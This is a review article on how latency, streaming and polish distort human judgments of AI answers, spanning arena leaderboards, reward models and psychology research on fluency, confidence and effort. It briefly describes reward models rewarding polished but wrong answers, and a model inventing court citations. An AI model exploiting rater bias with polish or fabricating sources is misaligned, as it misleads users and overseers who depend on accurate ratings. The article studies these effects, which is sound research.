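# How Speed and Polish Distort Human Judgments of AI Competence

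## What is being judged, and when do speed and polish count as confounds?

People judge the text produced by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in many settings. Raters pick the better of two answers, users decide whether to act on what a chatbot tells them, and lawyers, doctors and safety staff check AI output. Besides the content of an answer, they all see how long it took to arrive, whether it appeared word by word or all at once, and how smoothly it reads. Psychologists have studied for decades how such surface features sway judgments of truth and expertise, but research on whether they also distort judgments of AI is much newer.

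On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor typed a question that a model had recently answered, such as a request for the capital of France, the site chose at random whether to have the model write a new answer, which appeared gradually, or to replay a stored one, which appeared in a fraction of a second. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 stored answers that had received votes in both forms, each time against an answer from another model. The same text won 57% of the votes that named a winner when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once.

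Those voters cannot have been judging the text alone, because the text did not change. Whether that is a problem depends on what the votes are meant to measure, and people who cite them often leave that vague.

### Competence, one answer, and a service

A system is competent at some kind of work if it reliably produces correct and useful results. Competence is therefore a property of many answers, but a reader usually sees only one from each system. Suppose one model gets 90% of tax questions right, another gets 70% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a single question, both will be right 63% of the time and both wrong 3% of the time. So in about two comparisons out of three, the reader can't choose by correctness and chooses by something else, perhaps a better explanation or a tidier layout.

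The quality of a service is different again, because it includes the wait, the price, and whether the site stays up, as well as the content of the answers. A very competent model can be offered through a very poor service. In *compar:IA*, the French site's own team (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) presents its ranking as a record of relative user preferences and warns against treating it as a measure of performance on particular tasks. The team adds that comparing two answers can hide how good either one is in absolute terms, and can miss factual completeness or safety altogether.

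### Taking speed and polish apart

Latency is the time a person waits for an answer, and engineers measure its parts separately. *Time to first token* is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). Most chatbots then use *streaming*: they show the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The gap between one token and the next sets the streaming pace. For an answer of *n* tokens at a steady pace,

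$$\text{total time} \approx \text{time to first token} + (n-1) \times \text{time between tokens}.$$

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied only the delay before the first token. They set it at 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then released the text at a fixed 25 tokens a second. A 300-token answer would therefore finish after about 14, 21 or 32 seconds. The release rate is also about four times typical reading speed, which *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts at 6 tokens a second, so most readers would still be partway through when the last word arrived. A study that reports only "response time" could mean any of these quantities, and an effect of one may not hold for another.

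Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, so their first token may be part of that thinking rather than the answer. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, therefore records the time to the first *visible* token separately. That token can arrive tens of seconds after the first one, and the user experiences the longer wait.

The wait does not always come from the model. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) gives timings for a tool that researchers use to put chatbots into online studies. With streaming on, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds, depending on the set-up. Complete replies took a median of 12.5 to 16.1 seconds, mostly because the web page reveals text at 20 milliseconds per character, regardless of the model's speed. The compar:IA page shows neither answer until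 both models have begun, so a visitor cannot tell which of them was slow to start. It therefore seems safer to treat latency and streaming as part of *delivery*, meaning everything about how an answer reaches the reader apart from its text.

Polish, by contrast, is a property of the text. It covers the surface qualities that make writing read well: grammar, structure, formatting and an assured tone. Processing fluency is the ease a reader feels in perceiving, reading or understanding something. The two often occur together, but not always. A polished paragraph on contract law is easy for a solicitor to read but hard for a teenager. Larger type or a comfortable streaming pace may make a text easier to follow without changing the text itself. A researcher can count headings and lists in a file, but can only learn about fluency from readers. The distinction matters for the French case because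 delivery might have changed how easily the words read without changing their polish.

### The judgments at issue

A *preference label* records which of two answers a rater thinks is better. It combines the rater's judgments of different qualities into one choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater weighed correctness heavily or hardly at all. Tan and colleagues instead asked their participants to rate an assistant's clarity, relevance, understanding, thoughtfulness, usefulness and trustworthiness separately, along with whether it met their expectations.

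Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer to meet a deadline. *Overreliance* means acting on a wrong AI answer when checking or ignoring it would have served better. People can also ignore a correct answer, and a clumsy or badly timed answer might plausibly lead them to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that confident phrasing, citations and neat structure lead users to mistake stylistic polish for reliability. Testing this claim about behaviour requires observing what people do when a polished answer is wrong, because high ratings don't show that they would act on it.

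Professional or safety review is the judgment of someone whose job is to check, such as a lawyer reading a draft brief, a developer approving code, or an evaluator deciding whether a model is fit for release. Unlike casual voters, reviewers usually have relevant knowledge and a duty to use it, and other people bear the consequences when they miss something. But expertise does not guarantee that they will catch errors. Ibrahim and colleagues recall a case in which lawyers filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had made up. It is unclear from this case whether the cause was polish, haste, or ignorance that such systems invent sources.

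### From labels to rankings and reward models

Arenas are public sites that collect preference labels in bulk. The best known, now called Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor can keep chatting until one model seems better, then votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only afterwards. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing do not count toward the ranking.

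*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that anonymity stops voters from judging a model by its reputation. Voters still see the response's headings, length, tone and, depending on the site, pace.

Much now depends on these votes. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) reported in June 2026 that visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. AI developers and other companies buy detailed analyses of how their models perform.

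To turn votes into a ranking, Arena and compar:IA both use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a single number, its rating *r*, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It equals one half when the ratings are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If A is rated 1.2 and B 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and A should win about 69% of their decisive votes. Only the difference between ratings matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged.

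In practice the ratings are unknown at the start, so a computer works backwards from the recorded votes to find the ratings that would make those votes most probable. The site then sorts the models by rating. With two models and 100 votes, this is easy to do by hand. If A won 69, the best-fitting gap between the two ratings is the natural logarithm of 69/31, or about 0.8.

Suppose that A and B write equally good text, and A won its 69 votes because its answers were streamed while B's were retrieved from storage. The gap is still 0.8. The basic formula gives each model one number and doesn't account for why a model won, although analysts can add terms for length or formatting.

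Developers also use preference labels to train models. Many first train a *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score that predicts how much raters will like the answer. They usually train it with the Bradley-Terry formula, using scores for single answers in place of ratings for whole models, and adjust it until the answers that raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the labelled pairs. Termignon and colleagues name both methods as uses for the French votes, and Arena's *How It Works* says that the site shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers. If raters favor bulleted lists, either method can train the chatbot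 to write more of them.

### Confound, cue, or part of the target

A *confound* is a feature that affects a judgment without being part of what the judgment should measure. Researchers can test whether a feature affects a judgment by varying it, holding everything else fixed, and seeing how the votes change, but no experiment can settle what the judgment *should* measure. Arena acknowledges in its analysis of style that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation", and it chose to treat answer length, headers and lists as confounders.

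Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to delivery. Delivery is a confound if a leaderboard is meant to rank the text that models write, since a model whose answers came from storage more often would rank lower for no good reason. If the leaderboard is meant to rank the service people experience, delivery belongs in the score because fast answers are part of good service.

The sites' instructions don't settle whether speed should count. Arena asks visitors which answer "best fits your needs", so someone in a hurry who prefers the quicker of two equally good answers has followed the instructions. That vote becomes misleading when others treat it as a judgment of the writing, and more so when they treat it as a judgment of the model's competence.

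Even as a measure of service, a vote between two answers accounts poorly for waiting. If both models are slow, the delay cannot change which one wins, but the user still has to wait. In the French data, Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling the wait for the first pair of answers lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%.

A surface feature can also be real evidence of quality. *Cue validity* is how strongly an observable feature correlates with the hidden quality that people take it to show. Reasoning models tend to be both slow and strong, so across models a longer wait may well go with a better answer. A long wait caused by a crowded server is unrelated to the answer's quality, but it looks the same to the user. Whether polish is valid evidence also depends on what is being judged. Clear structure is part of what makes an explanation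 useful, so a rater asked about usefulness is right to reward it, but it doesn't make the explanation correct, since a well-made table can still contain a wrong drug dose.

Polish can be a valid cue to correctness and still distort a measurement of it. Suppose 80% of polished answers and 60% of rough ones are correct. A reader who can't check the answers should prefer the polished one. But once a ranking or reward model uses that preference as a measure of correctness, developers can gain by polishing wrong answers, and as more of them do so, the 20-point gap closes.

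## Why do easily processed words seem true and fluent speakers seem expert?

Most of the evidence that ease of reading sways belief comes from experiments on repetition, because reading a sentence once makes it easier to read again. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had college students rate their confidence in each of 60 claims. The claims were all plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. Examples include the true claim that lithium is the lightest metal and the false claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. The students gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some claims were repeated in later sessions. Students grew more confident in the repeated claims, whether true or false, while their confidence in the others stayed level.

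Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In most later experiments, people read a list of statements and then judge a second list, which mixes some of the same statements with new ones. Researchers can compare repeated statements with new ones (between items), or compare people's ratings of the same statement at the first and second meeting (within items). They usually report the difference in standard deviations:

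$$d = \frac{\text{mean rating when repeated} - \text{mean rating when new}}{\text{standard deviation of ratings}}$$

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies of the illusory truth effect and found *d* = 0.39 within items and 0.50 between items. These estimates are less reliable than they look because 23 of the studies gave no standard deviation, so the team had to substitute a value taken from the others (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021, *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*). Henderson and colleagues had planned a new meta-analysis but abandoned it because so many papers left out the necessary numbers.

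Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, went ahead with 182 studies and 31,184 participants, estimating many of the missing values. They also had to deal with publication bias. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant result, far more than one would expect if researchers published their failures too. A small study needs a large effect to reach significance, so this kind of bias makes small studies report larger effects than big ones. Ye and colleagues estimated that tendency and removed it, and the pooled effect fell from 0.57 to 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. (Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is *d* with a small correction for sample size.)

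If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles and found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by *d* = 1.12. Repetition therefore seems to move belief about a third as far as the actual truth of a news story does, though the comparison is rough because the materials differ.

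Results also vary widely around the average. The table shows Ye and colleagues' estimates for studies run under different conditions. The studies in each group differ in other ways too, so the gaps between rows are only a guide to how much the conditions matter.

| Condition | Effect of repetition (*g*) |
|---|---|
| At first exposure, people judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 |
| At first exposure, people did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
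| At first exposure, people simply read or listened | 0.47 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| No sign of whether a statement was true | 0.43 |
| A sign that it was true | 0.70 |
| A sign that it was false | −0.18 |

The effect seems to have depended a good deal on how researchers signalled falsehood. When researchers corrected people's answers after the first phase, people believed repeated statements less than new ones (Ye and colleagues put the effect at −0.90). Simple "false" labels did not reliably reduce the effect. The first result rests on only seven estimates and the second on five. The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements, between exact repeats and paraphrases, or between people who judged at their own pace and people who had five seconds.

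### How ease becomes a judgment of truth

Repetition makes a sentence easier to read, but it also leaves a memory of having seen it before. To separate the two, Reber and Schwarz (1999) changed only the colour of the print in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some appeared in a strong blue or red, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read on white. Students called the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones at about the chance rate. The effect was small (about *d* = 0.13).

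Researchers have since made statements easier to take in by other means. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) describes an experiment in which some participants judged the claim that the Australian rock singer Nick Cave was alive, and others judged the claim that he was dead. Seeing a portrait of him made people more likely to accept whichever claim they were given, presumably because it helped them picture him. Ease can therefore make a claim more believable regardless of what it asserts.

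Schwarz's explanation starts with how easy a text feels to process. Clear print, familiar words, a coherent argument and earlier exposure all make processing easier. People notice the ease, usually as something mildly pleasant, and the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth becomes slightly more active. They are much worse at noticing where the ease came from. In one study, people who read the instructions for an exercise routine in an awkward font mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the exercise itself, and expected it to be harder.

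People interpret ease of processing differently depending on the question they are asked. They take it as a sign that they have seen a word before when asked whether they have, and as a sign that the word stayed on the screen longer when asked how long it appeared. Both inferences rely on rules of thumb that are generally sound, since people do process familiar or clearly displayed things more easily.

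People apply different rules when they judge whether something is true. A claim that fits what a person already knows is easier to process than one that clashes with it, and a consistent story is easier to process than one that contradicts itself. Widely shared opinions also feel familiar because people hear them more often. People can therefore rely on ease instead of checking whether a claim fits what they know, is coherent or is widely shared. In an example from Schwarz, viewers watched a video of a group discussion and estimated that 57% of people shared an opinion they had heard once. The estimate rose to 72% when three speakers each voiced the opinion, and still rose to 67% when one speaker repeated it three times.

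If people learn from experience to link ease with truth, they should also be able to learn the opposite link. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested this by first having participants judge statements with obvious answers, such as the claim that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and telling them after each one whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours, so the statements that were easier to read were false. Participants then judged harder statements, some of which they had read earlier, and rated the repeated ones as less likely to be true than the new ones. They had applied a rule learned from colour to repetition, which suggests that the two kinds of ease felt alike.

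Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe ease of processing as a learned cue to truth. On this view, relying on ease is reasonable as long as true statements tend to be easier to process. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* similarly argues that it is rational to believe repeated claims more when their source usually tells the truth.

A later experiment complicates the idea that ease is a single feeling. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes how another team repeated Unkelbach's training but varied both colour and repetition in the final test. Participants applied the reversed rule to colour but still trusted repeated statements more than new ones. People may confuse two sources of ease when they meet only one, but tell them apart when both are present.

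Some psychologists doubt that ease of processing is the main cause. According to referential theory, a statement seems true when it activates memories that fit together, and repetition strengthens the links between those memories. Vogel and colleagues discuss a result that is hard for the fluency account to explain. After reading that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera, people responded faster to the statement that *Falstaff* was his last opera, but they believed it less. The words were easier to process, but the claim contradicted what they had just read. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times mix the ease of seeing the words with the ease of fitting their meaning to existing knowledge, and that only the second kind should have much effect on whether a statement seems true. This change to the fluency account makes the two theories hard to tell apart.

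Repetition also seems to affect a judgment at more than one point. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used a mathematical model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer "true" or "false". People read repeated statements faster and leaned towards "true" from the start. They may also have gathered evidence for "true" more quickly, but this appeared only when the analysis counted reading time as part of the decision.

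### Noticing the cause, knowing the answer, caring about accuracy

People stop relying on ease when they trace it to something irrelevant. Schwarz compares this to mood. Bad weather makes people gloomier about unrelated matters, but not once they attribute their mood to the weather. Similarly, readers who realize that the font makes a text difficult no longer hold the difficulty against whatever the text describes. *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 2000) found a similar pattern with rhyme. People rated rhyming sayings as more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning, but the advantage disappeared when they were told to separate what a saying claimed from how poetic it sounded.

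In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a falsehood, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt that Scots wear, made it more believable even to people who gave the correct answer on a separate test. They explained this with a model in which people first judge a claim by how easy it is to process and consult their knowledge only when they are not relying on that ease.

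*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reversed that order, putting knowledge first. The two models did about equally well on existing data, but two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to tell them apart, clearly favoured the knowledge-first model. If that holds up, ease matters mostly when a person doesn't know the answer or fails to recall it. It would also fit the finding, mentioned by Ye and colleagues, that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable.

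The effect persists even when researchers pay people for correct answers. Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first encounter it nearly removes the effect of later repetition, as the table shows, but this protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements may be false made no reliable difference across the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, although one team had found that a warning before the first reading helped.

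These experiments vary what people do when they first see a claim, then measure the effect of seeing it again. Someone comparing two AI answers is reading them for the first time, and the experiments don't show whether checking for truth keeps that reader from being swayed by how easy an answer is to read.

### Repetition is stronger than clear print

Colour contrast is a cleaner test of processing ease than repetition, but it has a weaker effect on truth ratings. Vogel and colleagues varied both at once, using paraphrases to repeat the content. In their first experiment, 264 online workers rated either how true or how attractive trivia statements looked, on a six-point scale. Repetition raised the average truth rating from 4.09 to 4.52, while strong contrast raised it only from 4.26 to 4.36. Repetition had no effect on attractiveness ratings, but contrast raised them by a full point.

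In the second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned only afterwards which judgment to make, so they had to attend to both its meaning and its look. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.82 points, and contrast raised them by 0.24. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people give most weight to the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question.

That conclusion may go too far. In the published reviews of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, a referee noted that nobody had matched the two manipulations for how easy they made the statements feel. Repetition may simply have made the statements feel easier than the other manipulation did.

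More seriously, the colour effect does not always appear. Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested it in two online studies in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier, but they did not judge those statements to be truer, even when an easily read statement suddenly followed several faint ones. After combining their results with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

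The sudden switch matters because people often seem to notice changes in ease more than ease itself. Schwarz argues that fluency has more influence when one item is easier to process than the next, which would make side-by-side comparisons of AI answers especially susceptible, but the evidence is thin. Aktepe and Heck found no effect of switching. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments where each person judged both repeated and new statements and experiments where separate groups judged each kind, although only five estimates came from the latter.

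Polish may still affect judgments of truth, even though the colour results are weak. Two AI answers on the same site usually share a typeface and background but differ in wording, order and explanation. These differences affect how easily a reader grasps the meaning, which seems to matter more for judgments of truth than how easily the text can be seen. However, the strong results come from repetition, and a person usually reads an AI answer once. Neither set of studies directly measures how good prose affects belief.

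### Writers, lecturers and bad microphones

People judge the source of a message as well as the message. Schwarz cites a 2010 study by Lev-Ari and Keysar, in which listeners found trivia less believable when the speaker's accent was hard to understand. The researchers had told listeners that the speakers were only reading out statements someone else had written, so the accent should have been irrelevant. But Souza and Markman (2013) looked for the same effect and did not find it.

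*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) provides more direct evidence about writers. Of 110 Stanford University students surveyed, 86% admitted to choosing complicated words in their essays to sound more intelligent. To test whether this worked, Oppenheimer took personal statements from graduate school applicants and replaced many of the words with longer ones from a thesaurus. The 71 students who read the statements were less willing to admit the writers of the more complex versions. In another experiment, students read one of two published translations of a passage by Descartes, and those who read the simpler one thought the author more intelligent.

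One weakness of the thesaurus experiment is that long synonyms swapped into a text often don't quite fit, and a reader who marks a writer down for that is responding to a real fault. Oppenheimer's font experiment avoids this problem by keeping the words the same. Students rated the author of a passage as less intelligent when the passage was in an ornate, hard-to-read font than when it was in Times New Roman.

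In his last experiment, some readers got a page from a printer that was low on toner, so the text was faint and it was obvious why it was hard to read. They rated the author as *more* intelligent than readers of a normal page did. They seem to have overcorrected for the poor printing.

For *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues filmed the same woman twice, giving the same roughly one-minute explanation of why calico cats are nearly always female. In one video she stood upright, made eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she hunched over her notes, read haltingly and looked away from the camera. Students who saw the smooth version rated her as more knowledgeable, better prepared and more effective. They also expected to remember about half of the material after ten minutes, while students who saw the halting version expected to remember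 about a quarter. Both groups remembered about a quarter when tested.

The script was identical, so the students could not have been responding to better content, and they did not learn reliably more. But in ordinary life a lecturer who speaks without notes probably does know the subject better than one who can't, so it was reasonable to guess that she was more knowledgeable, even though delivery was no guide to knowledge in this experiment. The students' predictions of how much they would remember are harder to defend.

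The best-known demonstration of this kind is also one of the weakest as an experiment. In *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor who knew nothing about mathematical game theory, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, and had him lecture on its use in the education of physicians. They had coached him to be warm and witty while filling the talk with invented words, contradictions and remarks that did not follow from each other. Three audiences totalling 55 people, most of them psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers or educators, heard him in person or on tape. They gave largely favourable answers to a questionnaire about the lecture.

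No comparison group heard a dull speaker or a sound lecture, so one can't tell how much of the approval came from his manner. His title and impressive introduction may also have contributed. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original recording to new groups of students, who also rated it favourably. But when asked directly whether they had learned anything, the students did not claim that they had. The original questionnaire did not include that question.

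In all these studies, people could hold the speaker or writer responsible for at least some of the roughness. In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz (2018) varied audio quality, which was outside the speaker's control. They played recordings of scientists' conference talks to one group in good sound and to another in poor sound. Listeners who heard the poor version thought less of both the research and the researcher. The same happened with interviews from *Science Friday*, an American radio programme, even though the host had introduced the scientists and their institutions.

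Poor sound can also make listeners miss words, and that alone might lower their opinion of a talk. In *Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) controlled for this by ensuring that listeners understood the clear and degraded recordings equally well. People heard short passages, such as extracts from job applications, in either a full, clear voice or the thin, tinny one that a cheap microphone produces. The tinny voice made speakers seem less intelligent, less credible and less worth hiring. The effect held for male and female speakers, different accents and obviously computer-generated voices.

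These results are in tension with the work on discounting. A bad microphone is as obvious a cause of difficulty as a printer low on toner, yet listeners did not discount it. Perhaps people discount a fault only when something prompts them to think about its cause. A faint page looks like a printing error, but a tinny voice may sound like the speaker's own. For judgments of AI, the sound studies are the closest match to a difference in delivery, because the words stay the same and only the sound quality changes.

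### Confidence works until someone checks

Polish includes an assured tone, which affects ease of reading and also implies that the speaker knows the subject. Psychologists call treating confidence as evidence of knowledge the *confidence heuristic*. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed people forecasts from two imaginary financial advisers. One gave moderate probabilities that shares would rise, and the other gave extreme ones. People tended to prefer the extreme adviser and judge that adviser more knowledgeable, even though the moderate adviser's probabilities matched the results better.

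Confident speakers can lose credibility when their errors are discovered. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had mock jurors read witness testimony. At first the jurors believed the more confident witness more. They then learned that the witnesses had been wrong about a minor detail. A witness who had been sure of that detail lost credibility, but one who had been confident about the main events and unsure of the detail did not lose credibility in the same way. The jurors had started to judge whether each witness's confidence matched what the witness knew.

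In many real situations nobody supplies the correction. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) compared advisers who differed in confidence and accuracy. When participants could see how the advice had turned out, they rated confident but inaccurate advisers poorly. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less willing to pay for an adviser's track record when the adviser sounded sure. Both effects are a particular concern when an AI gives an assertive answer that the user can't easily check.

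### Hard fonts and hard prose

If ease encourages people to accept things, difficulty might make them think harder. In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) tested this by giving 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. When the puzzles were printed clearly, 90% of students got at least one wrong, compared with 35% when they were printed in small, faint italics.

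The result became famous and then failed to replicate. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original data with 16 replication attempts, involving thousands of people in total. They found that a difficult font slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the share of correct answers, and they found no subgroup or setting in which it helped.

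Schwarz reports a similar finding about noticing errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, 88% of people who read the question in an easy font answered "two" and missed that the story is about Noah, compared with 52% of those who read it in a difficult font. The failed replications tested puzzle solving rather than spotting a false premise, so they don't directly overturn this result. They are still a good reason to run a large replication of it before anyone tries to make reviewers more careful by making text harder to read.

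Difficult writing can also impress readers. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, rewrote passages from management journals to make them easier or harder to read without changing the content. The 32 academics who judged the passages rated the research as more competent in the harder versions, the opposite of what Oppenheimer found with students and personal statements. One plausible reason is that academics have learned to associate dense writing with serious research, much as Unkelbach's participants learned to associate faint print with truth. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, and the two studies also used different texts and questions.

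Mathematics can have the same effect on readers who can't follow it. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the summaries of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence to one summary with an equation that came from an unrelated paper and made no sense there. Participants tended to judge the research with the equation as higher quality, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

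## What do people infer from how long someone takes to answer?

A pause before an answer can lower people's opinion of someone, as when a quiz contestant hesitates and seems unsure, or raise it, as when a doctor takes her time over a scan and seems careful. Psychologists have found both reactions, which seem to depend largely on what people believe about the task.

### A pause as a sign of doubt

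Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, recorded people answering general-knowledge questions and played the replies to listeners, who rated how likely each speaker was to know the answer. They gave lower ratings when the answer came after a longer delay or ended on a rising tone. Slow speakers may differ from quick ones in other ways, so Brennan and Williams also edited the recordings to put a gap of either one or five seconds before a reply. The longer gap again lowered ratings, and an "um" or "uh" lowered them further.

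But when the speaker said "I don't know", the longer gap made listeners think the speaker *more* likely to know the answer. This is presumably because someone with no idea can say so at once, while someone who feels close to the answer keeps searching for it.

A pause is ambiguous. Barr points out in *Trouble in Mind* that a speaker may pause because they can't recall a word, doubt the claim, or need time to plan a complicated sentence. The silence sounds the same to the listener in each case, although needing time to plan a sentence is weak evidence of how well the speaker knows the subject.

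People also treat speed as a sign of certainty when someone chooses between actions. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) described two men who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided only after long deliberation. Readers rated Justin's certainty at 6.17 out of 7 and Nate's at 2.33. When both men kept the money, readers thought Justin had the worse character, and when both handed the wallet in, they thought he had the better one. Deciding quickly made a choice seem more wholehearted, whether the choice was good or bad.

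### Time as a sign of work

When people can't easily judge a product's quality, they may go by how much time or work seems to have gone into it. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) called this the *effort heuristic*. In one experiment, people compared two paintings by the same artist. The experimenters told some viewers that one painting had taken her four hours and the other much longer, and swapped the times for others. People thought more highly of whichever painting had supposedly taken longer.

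The finding has only partly held up. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the painting experiment and a similar one about a poem. They reproduced the painting result but not the poem result, according to *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's online register of replications. A revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results.

Even for paintings, whether people infer quality from long hours depends on what they think good art requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, reminded some participants of the idea that good art takes effort, and others of the idea that it takes talent. Only those reminded of effort made this inference. Cho and Schwarz could also bring either idea to mind just by changing whether they asked first about the painting's quality or the artist's talent.

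Few people would admire a shopper who spent ten minutes choosing between two nearly identical microwaves, although the effort heuristic, taken literally, implies that more time is always better. In *Thought Calibration*, Kupor, Tormala and colleagues (2014) had 116 students read about Ted, who took either 30 seconds or nearly ten minutes to pick a microwave. In the easy version, the two ovens differed only in their shade of grey. In the hard version, they had different features that were difficult to compare.

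Students rated a decision by a man named Ted, who chose the same oven in every condition. When the choice was hard, they rated his decision 4.92 out of 7 if he had taken his time and 3.84 if he had rushed. When it was easy, they rated a slow decision 4.70 and a quick one 5.16, although a difference that small could have arisen by chance. Kupor and colleagues concluded that people want the amount of thought to fit the difficulty of the decision.

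In another of their experiments, 347 participants waited in real time for a man called Mark, who they believed was linked to them online and choosing between the same microwaves. Their screens moved on after either 15 or 90 seconds, when he had supposedly decided. When the choice was hard, people were more willing to take Mark's advice if he had been slow (4.27 against 3.57). When it was easy, they were more willing if he had been quick (4.38 against 3.91). However, they had just answered a question about whether Mark had thought the right amount, which may have made them pay more attention to his timing.

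The same principle could explain the quiz recordings. Someone who knows a fact can usually recall it in a moment, so a long pause suggests doubt, but a forecast or a diagnosis takes thought, so a pause may suggest care. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and neither team tested it.

### Showing the work

People waiting for a website can't always tell whether it is working or stuck. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) studied what happens when a site shows its work. They had 266 people search a mock travel site for the same trip. Some got results immediately, while others waited 10 to 60 seconds, watching either a progress bar alone or one with a changing list of the sites supposedly being searched. Everyone saw the same flights at the same prices. People who had watched the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96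 for people who had seen only the bar.

Longer waits did not add to this benefit, although the site needed some delay to show its work. Buell and Norton stretched or compressed the animation so that everyone saw the same number of searches, however long they waited. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, with or without the display.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites, one that gave instant results and one that made them wait, and chose between them. When the slower site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% did. Each of the four groups had only about 30 people, so 62% is not reliably more than half. The evidence that showing the work makes waiting more acceptable is therefore stronger than the evidence that people prefer to wait.

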